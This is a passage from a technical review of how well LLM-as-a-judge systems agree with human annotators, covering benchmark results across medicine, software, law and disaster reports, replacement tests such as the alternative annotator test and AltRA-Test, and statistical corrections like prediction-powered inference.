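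Agreement did not transfer reliably even within a task. All six models in the main results matched human ratings less well on the 2023 data than on the 2020 data, for both English–German and Chinese–English translations. One possible reason is that the later translation systems were closer in quality, which makes their outputs harder to rank.

Changing the model and prompt also changes agreement on the same dataset. Liu and colleagues' G-Eval, which used GPT-4, had average correlations of 0.514 on SummEval and 0.588 on Topical-Chat. GPT-4o, a later model, reached only 0.35 and 0.26 in JUDGE-BENCH. The two teams may have calculated their averages differently, but an author who uses GPT-4o with a new prompt can't assume the earlier figures apply. The best-known model also isn't always the best choice. The open model Mixtral-8x22B reached 0.54 on SummEval.

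When the task was to assign scores, all the models correlated better with non-expert annotators than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, while experts apply stricter standards, but they call this speculative. The experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Still, agreement with crowd workers is doubtful evidence for an automated judge meant to replace doctors or lawyers.

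The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. This is a problem for anyone who validates a judge on human-written essays and then uses it to score chatbots. Here too, the two kinds of text came largely from different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote them.

### Overall quality and individual criteria

Yang and colleagues compared agreement across criteria in the 70 hand-annotated papers, including only criteria with more than ten reported comparisons between a judge and people. The median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, where results varied widely. Judges also matched people poorly on whether a text was useful for its task.

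Most of the published evidence, including Zheng and colleagues' figure of over 80% agreement, concerns overall quality or correctness. Authors are therefore most likely to find a reassuring figure to cite when they use a judge to assess one of these criteria.

The 70 papers used different judges, datasets and annotators, so the medians can't show how much of the difference is due to the criterion. Fluency may also have become hard to rank because most recent models write fluently, so annotators have to rank texts that barely differ. But studies that hold more of these conditions constant, such as *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, also find large differences between criteria. In JUDGE-BENCH, every model did poorly at judging how engaging a text was, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability and verbosity.

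A judge's overall verdict may not follow from its scores on the criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much of the verdict the rubric explains. They argue that without clear objectives, a judge-based benchmark can produce rankings that look certain but are largely noise.

### Medicine, software and law

Published results from medicine look better than those in JUDGE-BENCH. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* gives these ranges for agreement between judges and experts:

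| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The highest raw agreement came from four models that jointly scored multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines, which the researchers checked on 500 items. Another judge reached agreement of 0.89 when it compared 13,290 statements in hospital summaries with patients' records. Agreement was lower for open-ended or subjective tasks, for example 0.73 for mental health counselling. It also varied by task for the same model. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88 on the quality of medical images but a correlation of only 0.483 on the safety of counselling replies.

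These are good results for narrow tasks with explicit rubrics, but researchers chose to publish them, usually for judges they had designed for the task. Bavaresco and colleagues instead ran all their models on every dataset and published the failures too, including kappas close to zero on medical safety. A researcher with a new medical task should probably expect agreement somewhere between those kappas and the good results above.

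Agreement also depends on which human reference is used. The judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items agreed with the majority on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is an easy standard when experts disagree, because several verdicts count as agreement. If a later paper cites the 83% to support comparisons with a majority vote, it overstates the judge's agreement by 32 percentage points.

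*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found a similar problem in a test of whether medical chatbots express enough uncertainty when they lack information. On 50 answers, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Combining the judges' verdicts did not fix this, partly because the voting rule counted a two–two split as a pass. Whether the chatbots appeared safe therefore depended on the choice of clinician and voting rule.

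In a study covered by the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 was used as a judge, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on unaltered medical concepts but 0.24 on concepts the researchers had changed. The second figure matters more if the judge is meant to catch mistakes, and validation on ordinary outputs alone would have missed it.

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored by hand 150 model outputs from each of three software engineering tasks. On translating code, the best judges reached a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the human scores, compared with 0.34 for ChrF++, a metric based on overlapping characters. On writing code from a description, the best judge reached 0.69 and ChrF++ reached 0.65. Wang and colleagues consider the judges near-human on these two tasks, but not on summarising code. The judges were also unreliable at choosing between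 two outputs, often changing their verdict when the order was swapped. Agreement with humans on scoring individual outputs therefore doesn't validate a judge for pairwise comparison, even with the same model and task.

A judge can also be good enough to rank systems while giving the wrong scores. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students checked 323 verdicts by GPT-5.4 without seeing its scores or the names of the answering models. The judge was about half a point stricter than the human team on a five-point scale. It was most reliable at the extremes, where the team agreed with 89% of its 1s and 90% of its 5s. The human scores put the 15 models in much the same order as the judge's did, although GPT-5.4 was one of those models and could have favoured itself.

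This new check on Colombian law solidly supports the benchmark's ranking. Evidence from another legal task would have been a poor guide. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the judges' scores for human rights cases correlated only weakly with the annotators' average. Even there, all three annotators ranked the three experimental settings in the same order, and the automated ranking was stable across judges. Conclusions about averages can hold when scores for individual cases are unreliable, but researchers need human labels to find out whether they do.

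### The same task with human and machine text

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared judges on professional and machine-written situation reports, which tell humanitarian organisations what is happening after a disaster. Kumar derived a list of 15 kinds of information that these reports normally contain, such as casualties, funding and access problems. Judges then marked each kind as absent, partial or present in 121 professional reports and 261 reports that language models had written from social media posts.

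To validate the judges, Kumar labelled 100 items from reports on Cyclone Idai without seeing their verdicts. Each item was one kind of information in one report, and half came from professional reports. The overall results were:

| Judge | Items compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 0.790 | 0.592 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 0.828 | 0.617 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 90 | 0.856 | 0.681 |
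| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0.910 | 0.799 |

Kumar's plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't say which measure. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only Gemini passed on kappa. Raw agreement was an easy test because 72 of the 100 items had the same human label, so a script that always gave that label would also have passed.

Agreement was also lower on machine-written reports than on professional ones, which the overall figures don't show. Luna's kappa was 0.762 on professional reports and 0.470 on machine-written ones. Gemini's fell less, from 0.861 to 0.730. Someone who validated Luna only on professional reports would have judged it good enough and then used it on machine-written ones, where its agreement was much lower.

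With 50 items of each kind, a kappa near 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so chance could account for part of Luna's drop. The study also had only one annotator, who had approved the list of 15 categories, and all the items came from one cyclone. But the result points in the same direction as JUDGE-BENCH, and it avoids that study's main weakness because the task and the annotator were the same for both kinds of text.

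### Conclusions that depend on the judge

Kumar's choice of judge also affected whether people or models appeared to write more complete reports. Gemini gave the best set of machine-written reports on Cyclone Idai an average of 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. Luna gave the best machine-written set 0.819 and the professional reports 0.845. DeepSeek and Qwen also scored the professional reports higher.

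The machines' lead in Gemini's scores was far from statistically significant, so a careful author would not have claimed a win for them, but they would still have topped a leaderboard. The ranking came from the judge that agreed best with the human labels, so validation alone didn't prevent a misleading result. Part of the cause was probably a limit on how much text the judges read. When Kumar had Gemini read 12 long professional reports in full, their average score rose by 0.056, about nine times the machines' lead.

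Ratings from a more general prompt were not consistently correlated with completeness across disasters. Kumar asked Gemini to rate the usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility of machine-written reports, and compared these ratings with the reports' completeness. The correlation was 0.25 for Cyclone Idai but negative for Hurricanes Irma and Maria, and none of the three was significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini judged completeness for the cyclone and Luna judged it for the hurricanes. Still, a researcher who had seen only the Idai result might have concluded that general ratings were a weak but reasonable guide to completeness.

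Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed that changing the prompt can alter the conclusions for a task and the order of the models being compared. Their judges chose between a correct and an incorrect piece of code. The researchers left the code unchanged and added cues to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority or the name of a model. Cues that favoured the correct option raised the judges' accuracy, and cues that favoured the incorrect one lowered it.

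The problem extended beyond small open models. On test generation, a distracting addition to the prompt cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. These figures measure accuracy against known answers, not agreement with human ratings, but they also suggest that when a paper cites an earlier validation of a judge but adds model names to the prompt or rewrites the instructions, the old figure may no longer apply.

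### Whether newer judges have closed the gap

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks, which together led to about 541,000 judgments:

- MT-bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences.
- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one answer has been marked as better.
- JudgeBench, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH, supplied 350 items with labels for objective correctness.

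The table gives kappa for six of the judges:

| Judge | Released | MT-bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |

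Newer models were much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, kappa roughly doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and was higher still for Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement could be larger in practice, because Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning that several newer models normally do before answering.

On MT-bench, the three OpenAI models scored almost the same, and all 21 judges had kappas between 0.376 and 0.511. A judge's rank on MT-bench did not reliably predict its rank on other benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and about half of the judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all of them. The small gaps between MT-bench scores exaggerate some of these changes in rank, but Llama's drop to a kappa of 0.283 on JudgeBench is a real failure on that task.

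Norman and colleagues emphasise that raw agreement on MT-bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this doesn't fit their own figures. If chance agreement is about a third, as they say, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 should give a kappa of about 0.77, not 0.511. They probably left out ties when they calculated raw agreement but included them in kappa. Raw agreement of about 67% with ties included would give the published kappa, and Zheng and colleagues reported a similar figure for GPT-4, 66%.

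The same arithmetic also supports a more favourable reading of the flat results. The human annotators in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with each other 63% to 67% of the time with ties included, a kappa of roughly 0.45 to 0.5, which the best automated judges already match. MT-bench may have stopped showing progress because its human votes are too inconsistent for a better judge to score higher.

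Some known biases have also shrunk. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of the 21 judges, although they tested only one prompt. Some judges still favored an answer because of its position. A judge without this bias would choose the first answer half the time when shown each pair in both orders. Some judges came very close to that rate, but GPT-5.4 was 8.3 percentage points away and GPT-4o was 4.5, so the newer model was more biased.

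Judges can also favour their own text, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in a 2024 paper that Kumar cites. In 2023, GPT-4 showed a related bias when it gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than freelance writers' summaries, even where people had preferred the writers' work. Norman and colleagues did not test for this kind of preference, so their results don't show whether newer judges still have it.

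The Colombian law study shows that a model can judge a benchmark in which it also competes without distorting the ranking much, but that study compared models with other models. When a paper uses a judge to claim that a model writes as well as a person, a preference for machine text would bias the result towards that claim. Measuring the judge's agreement with human annotators on chatbot answers alone would not reveal this preference.

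## Tests of whether a judge may replace human annotators

Authors who compare a judge with human annotators still have to decide whether the agreement is good enough. Many use a fixed threshold, such as a kappa of 0.6 or a correlation of 0.8. Since 2025, researchers have proposed testing instead whether the judge does about as well as another annotator would.

### Fixed thresholds

The usual names for ranges of kappa, such as "substantial", come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. Authors often use one of these boundaries as a pass mark or choose their own. Kumar required agreement of at least 0.7 from judges of disaster reports, and Han and colleagues required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80, which they call the conventional threshold for a "very strong" correlation.

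No single agreement threshold suits every task, because human–human agreement varies. Across the 20 datasets used in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), Krippendorff's alpha between human annotators ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. It was 0.88 for naming the objects in small photos and 0.28 for choosing between chatbot answers. A threshold of 0.6 would accept judges much worse than a typical annotator at the first task and reject almost any judge at the second, since people don't come close to 0.6 themselves.

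Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that no value of kappa, correlation or accuracy has been established at which a model can replace people. Comparing the judge with the majority label doesn't solve the problem, because individual annotators also disagree with the majority. A judge that matches the majority 70% of the time could be better or worse than a person.

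### The alternative annotator test

A judge passes Calderon and colleagues' test if it represents a group of human annotators about as well as a member of the group does. The test requires at least three annotators and a random sample of items. With two annotators, it would show only which of them the judge resembles more.

The test has six steps:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how close the judge is to the remaining annotators, and how close the left-out annotator is to them. For labels, closeness is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it depends on the root-mean-square difference from their scores.
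3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out annotator (ρᶠ), and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the judge (ρʰ). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is greater than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the results for multiple tests.
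6. Calculate the winning rate, ω, which is the share of annotators against whom the judge passes the corrected test. A winning rate of at least 0.5 justifies using the judge.

The hypothesis in step 4 is:

ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

Researchers test it with a paired t-test:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the annotator's share minus the judge's share, s is the standard deviation of the per-item differences, and n is the number of items. A more negative t is stronger evidence for the judge. A "win" means only that the judge isn't worse than the annotator by more than the margin.

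The correction in step 5 is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It suits this test because the comparisons overlap, with each annotator serving as part of the reference for the others. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the i-th of m values with this threshold:

(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

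The largest p-value within its threshold counts as a win, as do all smaller ones. With three annotators, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027, and the judge needs two wins to pass.

Calderon and colleagues recommend using 50 to 100 items, with at least 30 for the t-test to be appropriate. They suggest a margin of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

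For choosing between several judges, "The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge" recommends comparing the average of ρᶠ over all annotators instead of the winning rate. With three annotators, the winning rate can take only four values, and it doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one.

### One comparison in numbers

Suppose a judge is at least as close to the group as the left-out annotator on 70% of items, the annotator is at least as close as the judge on 80%, and the margin is 0.15. The observed difference of −0.10 is within the margin, but that could be due to chance. The researchers need evidence that the true difference is greater than −0.15, which is 0.05 below the observed one.

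If the standard error is 0.06, the observed difference is only 0.83 standard errors above −0.15. A one-sided 5% test requires about 1.65, so the judge fails. If the standard error is 0.03, the difference is 1.67 standard errors above −0.15, and the judge narrowly passes with a p-value of about 0.048 before the correction. After the correction, with three annotators, no p-value above 0.027 can count as a win, so the judge would lose this comparison.

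The shares also show how many items this would take. They add up to 150%, so the judge and annotator tied on half of the items, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.7. A standard error of 0.06 corresponds to about 136 items and one of 0.03 to about 544. To win after correction, the judge would need more than 700 items and would also have to beat the other two annotators. If the judge and annotator had been level at 75% each, about 85 items would have been enough.

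The recommended 50 to 100 items are therefore suitable for judges that are about as good as the annotators or better. A judge that is slightly worse but still within the margin will usually fail the test at this sample size, so such a failure doesn't show that the judge is unacceptable.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a prompt that contained no examples, the models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o had these results on the five datasets with labels:

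| Dataset | Task | Human–human agreement (Fleiss's kappa) | GPT-4o matches the majority | Margin | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Relation between two words | 0.26 | 38% | 0.1 | 0.5 (pass) |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support for queer teenagers | 0.53 | 63% | 0.2 | 0.75 (pass) |
| MT-bench | Choice between chatbot answers | 0.49 | 68% | 0.2 | 0 (fail) |
| Framing | Framing of climate articles | 0.57 | 80% | 0.15 | 1.0 (pass) |
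| CEBaB-A | Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 0.74 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 (pass) |

GPT-4o passed the test for replacing human annotators on WAX with 38% accuracy but failed it on MT-bench with 68%, so no fixed accuracy threshold could have produced both results. The WAX annotators chose among 16 relations and agreed only a third of the time, which made 38% a respectable result.

MT-bench, the source of the "over 80%" figure, was the only dataset on which no model passed with any prompt. This may be due more to the data than to the judges. The test used 120 items with about two annotators each, so leaving one annotator out usually left a single person as the reference.

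Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies to queer teenagers, every model judged sensitivity well but failed on four of the ten criteria. A pass on a whole dataset therefore doesn't justify using the judge for every criterion in it.

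Results also depended on the prompt. No model passed on SummEval without examples, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro did when the prompt included four summaries with human scores. Asking models to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases.

The choice of margin can decide the result. With margins above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, while with margins below 0.05, all of them failed on every dataset but one. The test replaces an arbitrary agreement threshold with a margin that also requires judgment, but the margin has a clear meaning and researchers can defend it in terms of cost.

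The suggested margins are most lenient for expert annotators, because experts are expensive and their labels are usually reliable. But mistakes do the most harm in some expert tasks, such as checking medical advice. Calderon and colleagues say that the consequences of mistakes should influence the margin, which is a good reason to use a margin below 0.2 in medicine. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that lets their judge pass.

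### Annotators who label different items

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with individual people, so each person must label a reasonable number of items that others have also labelled. In crowdsourced data, many people may label only a few items each, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues, who include all three developers of the original test, report that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet its requirements.

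Their own test, AltRA-Test, compares panels instead of individuals. For each item, a program draws three human labels at random and then replaces one of them with the judge's label. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel (Rₕ) and for the mixed panel, and repeats this many times with new random samples of items. The judge passes if the mixed panel's agreement, plus a margin, is higher than the human panel's in at least 95% of the repetitions. For panels of three, the default margin is:

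ε = 0.1 × (1 − Rₕ)

This allows disagreement to rise by at most a tenth, so adding the judge may lower agreement by up to 0.04 if human agreement is 0.60, and by up to 0.08 if it is 0.20.

Omar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the correct labels and controlled how often people and judges made mistakes. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate judges. When the two tests wrongly accepted judges at the same rate, the new test accepted more of the more accurate judges than the original did.

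One real dataset allowed a similar check, because its photos had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This suggests that the test measures what it should, although naming objects in photos is a much clearer task than most that researchers give to judges.

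Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) when prompted to reason step by step. The number rose to 95 (47%) if each model used whichever prompt worked best, but choosing the prompt after seeing the results makes passing easier. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. On one of those four, human agreement was 0.90, and replacing one person with the best judge reduced it to 0.61. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17.

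### The rule in *Judge's Verdict*

Han and colleagues use a simpler rule. Their three annotators form three pairs, each with its own kappa. They compare the judge's average kappa with the mean and standard deviation of these human values:

z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

In Han and colleagues' test, a judge must first reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of 54 judges did. A judge that passes counts as human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human mean of 0.801, which is a z-score between −1 and 1. Twenty-three of the 36 were human-like, and another four had z-scores above 1, which Han and colleagues call "super-consistent".

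The rule takes human disagreement into account, but it estimates the standard deviation from only three values. If the three annotators are about equally consistent, the range becomes very narrow and a good judge can fall outside it. If one of them is careless, the range widens and worse judges can qualify. The result also depends on the chosen cutoff of one standard deviation. With a cutoff of 0.5, 18 judges would have been human-like or super-consistent, and with 1.96, 33 would have been.

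The published z-scores don't quite match the rule either. A judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of −0.04, which implies a human mean of about 0.78 instead of 0.801. Han and colleagues say the human average varies with the judge in the group, but their formula uses only the human pairs. The z-scores also imply a standard deviation of about 0.025. With that standard deviation and a mean of 0.801, some judges listed as human-like, such as gpt-oss-20b with a kappa of 0.765, would be too far below the mean to qualify.

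Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistent judges may be more reliable than people or may oversimplify complex cases. A judge that usually sides with the majority can agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on MT-bench, so a high z-score is not a bad sign in itself. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority label gets a perfect advantage share of 1 in their test.

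### When several ratings are defensible

These tests all treat an annotator's label as that person's whole opinion of an item. But an annotator may think two labels are reasonable and pick one because the instructions require it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy, which arises when the criteria allow more than one valid interpretation.

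Suppose that annotators and a judge would all select both "toxic" and "not toxic" for a sarcastic comment if they could select every reasonable label. When they must pick one, the annotators tend to pick "not toxic" and the judge picks "toxic". The comparison records a disagreement, although all of them would have selected both labels. On another comment, two raters can pick the same label even though they would differ on which labels are reasonable.

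An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the problem with a formula:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the distribution of the sets of labels that raters consider reasonable for an item, E represents rating mistakes, F describes how raters pick one label from a set, and O is the distribution of labels that researchers see. Different combinations of θ and F can produce the same O, so researchers can't work out from single labels what raters considered reasonable, even if nobody made a mistake. They can if the task offers a "maybe" option and tells raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Researchers can also let raters select every label they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the selected labels a response set.

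Most validation uses neither. The early version lists 20 papers that compared judges with a single label per item, and 14 of them measured raw agreement.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced choices can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

A case study of toxic comments in the early version shows how raw agreement can select the wrong judge. The data had only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often raters who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted that label. If they never would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges at matching human decisions about which comments to block. If they would have accepted it 30% of the time, Mistral Small was the best, matching 84% of the decisions, compared with 55% for Claude.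 Raw agreement selected Claude in both cases.

Nobody measured the real percentage for the human raters. The two models that aligned best with them had values of 32% and 44%, which makes the assumed 30% plausible but doesn't confirm it. Raising the assumed percentage from 0% to 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

The problem also affects the alternative annotator test and AltRA-Test when the human labels are forced choices. A judge could fail because it resolves ambiguous cases differently from people, or pass because it happens to resolve them the same way. Collecting response sets for at least some items would show how common ambiguous cases are.

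### Matching poor annotators

A mediocre judge can pass any of these tests if the annotators are careless or don't understand the task, because it may then represent the group as well as they do. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't fully prevent researchers from deliberately hiring weak annotators to make a judge look good.

Noisy labels can make passing harder because they increase the standard error. In simulations, judges needed more items to pass when both they and the annotators were less accurate. But passing became easier when there were many possible labels and the annotators were unreliable, because the judge and the left-out annotator often both disagreed with the other annotators and so tied.

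In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass their test when agreement between human annotators fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall below that threshold, including comparisons of synthetic speech, where agreement was 0.01. A pass on such data means that replacing a person with the judge changes little, because the human labels were not informative.

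Readers can recognise this problem only if authors report human–human agreement next to the test result. Calderon and colleagues also ask authors to describe the annotators' expertise, training and instructions and to publish the labels. When agreement is low, they recommend more items and a margin below 0.1.

If only one expert is available, a suggested alternative is to use that expert's labels as the reference and test whether the judge or a group of non-experts comes closer to them. This avoids treating the non-experts' labels as correct, but a judge can still pass easily if the non-experts are poorly qualified.

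A judge can agree closely with human annotators and still be wrong, because both may make the same mistakes. Tests based only on human labels can't detect these shared errors.

### Rare and serious errors

A judge can also pass by doing well on common, easy items. In SummEval, 89% of the majority scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. Calderon and colleagues point out that a judge that always answered 5 would pass their test, because it would tie with the left-out annotator on most items. Mistral 7B came close to doing this. It was the only model whose scores were similarly skewed, and its advantage share for consistency was 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the other models. Its correlation with human scores across all four SummEval criteria was only 0.12.

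The same can happen with safety. The invented judge from the start agreed with people on 174 of 200 answers but identified only 2 of the 20 unsafe ones. If three experts agree on every label, each expert matches the others on 100% of answers and the judge matches them on 87%. With the suggested margin of 0.2 for experts, the judge beats all three and passes with a winning rate of 1. With a margin of 0.15, the judge fails, but a script that marks every answer safe still passes.

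Calderon and colleagues offer a correction for such unbalanced data. It weights each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that safe and unsafe answers count equally. The judge's share then falls from 87% to about 53%, the average of 96% on safe answers and 10% on unsafe ones, and the judge fails the test by a wide margin. Studies with unbalanced labels should therefore use the weighted version.

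However, weighting can't make up for too few examples. If 2 of 100 answers are unsafe, the result depends mostly on those two, and the effective sample size in the weighted test falls to about 8.

A judge's errors can also be concentrated in particular groups of raters. Omar and colleagues tested judges on DICES-350, a set of conversations rated for safety by people from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four models passed when the test pooled all raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed within every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models, failed among Latinx raters.

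Most of these problems don't show up in a random sample of 100 items with one overall result. If a judge has to catch dangerous answers, researchers need to find additional dangerous answers, have people label them, and report how many the judge misses. The study of fake citations did something similar with its second sample.

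## Using human labels to correct a judge's scores

A judge that passes a replacement test can still produce a different pass rate from the one human raters would give. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the usual practice, in which researchers collect human ratings, show that the judge agrees with them, and then report only the judge's scores. Kim proposes treating the human ratings as the main measurement and the judge's scores as supplementary data. Researchers can then use the human sample to correct the judge's error instead of only deciding whether it is tolerable.

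*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) showed that a judge that agrees with people on 87% of outputs can still overstate or understate a system's pass rate by up to 13 points. The error can go in opposite directions for two systems, so agreement alone guarantees a correct ranking only if their pass rates differ by more than 26 points, and leading models often differ by only a few.

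### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a correction for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions but few real measurements, for example of protein structures. It averages the predictions, uses the real measurements to estimate how far off they are on average, and subtracts that error. Applied to a judge, the formula is:

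corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all outputs − (judge's pass rate on the human-labelled sample − human pass rate on the same sample)

The result is correct on average however poor the judge is, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under study. The judge's quality affects only the width of the 95% interval:

± 1.96 × √(σ²ₑ / n + σ²ⱼ / N)

Here n is the number of outputs that people labelled, N is the number that only the judge scored, σ²ₑ is the variance of the judge's errors and σ²ⱼ is the variance of its verdicts. N is usually so large that the first term determines most of the width.

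Survey statisticians had long used the same calculation under the name "difference estimator". Dorner and colleagues trace its history in language-model evaluation to a 2018 paper by Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, who used an essentially equivalent method to correct metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. With the metrics of the time, the method made human labels only about 10% more efficient. From 2023, several teams applied prediction-powered inference to LLM judges. The gain was rarely equivalent to more than 50% extra human labels and always less than 100%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the method to compare metrics by how much annotation each one saves.

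### Misclassification correction

In November 2025, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposed a different correction. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A judge's passes include good outputs that it rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes. If θ is the share of outputs that people would pass, the judge's pass rate p is:

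p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the human ones. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other numbers.

The human labels supply the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which are themselves uncertain. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

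variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ outputs that people passed, and q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ outputs that people failed. Scoring more outputs with the judge shrinks only the first term.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 human labels. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the judge's raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

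### One example by both methods

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People and the judge both label a further 200 outputs, drawn at random from the same system:

| | Humans: pass | Humans: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 140 | 18 | 158 |
| **Judge: fail** | 8 | 34 | 42 |
| **Total** | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The judge passes 79% of the sample and people pass 74%, so the judge's pass rate is 5 points too high. Prediction-powered inference subtracts that difference from the judge's overall pass rate of 80%, which gives a corrected estimate of 75%.

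For the misclassification correction, the sensitivity is 140/148, or 0.946, and the specificity is 34/52, or 0.654. J, their sum minus 1, is 0.600, so the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.654 − 1) / 0.600, or about 75.7%.

| Method | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80.0% | ±0.8 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 74.0% | ±6.1 points |
| Misclassification correction | 75.7% | ±7.1 points |
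| Prediction-powered inference | 75.0% | ±5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 74.7% | ±4.7 points |

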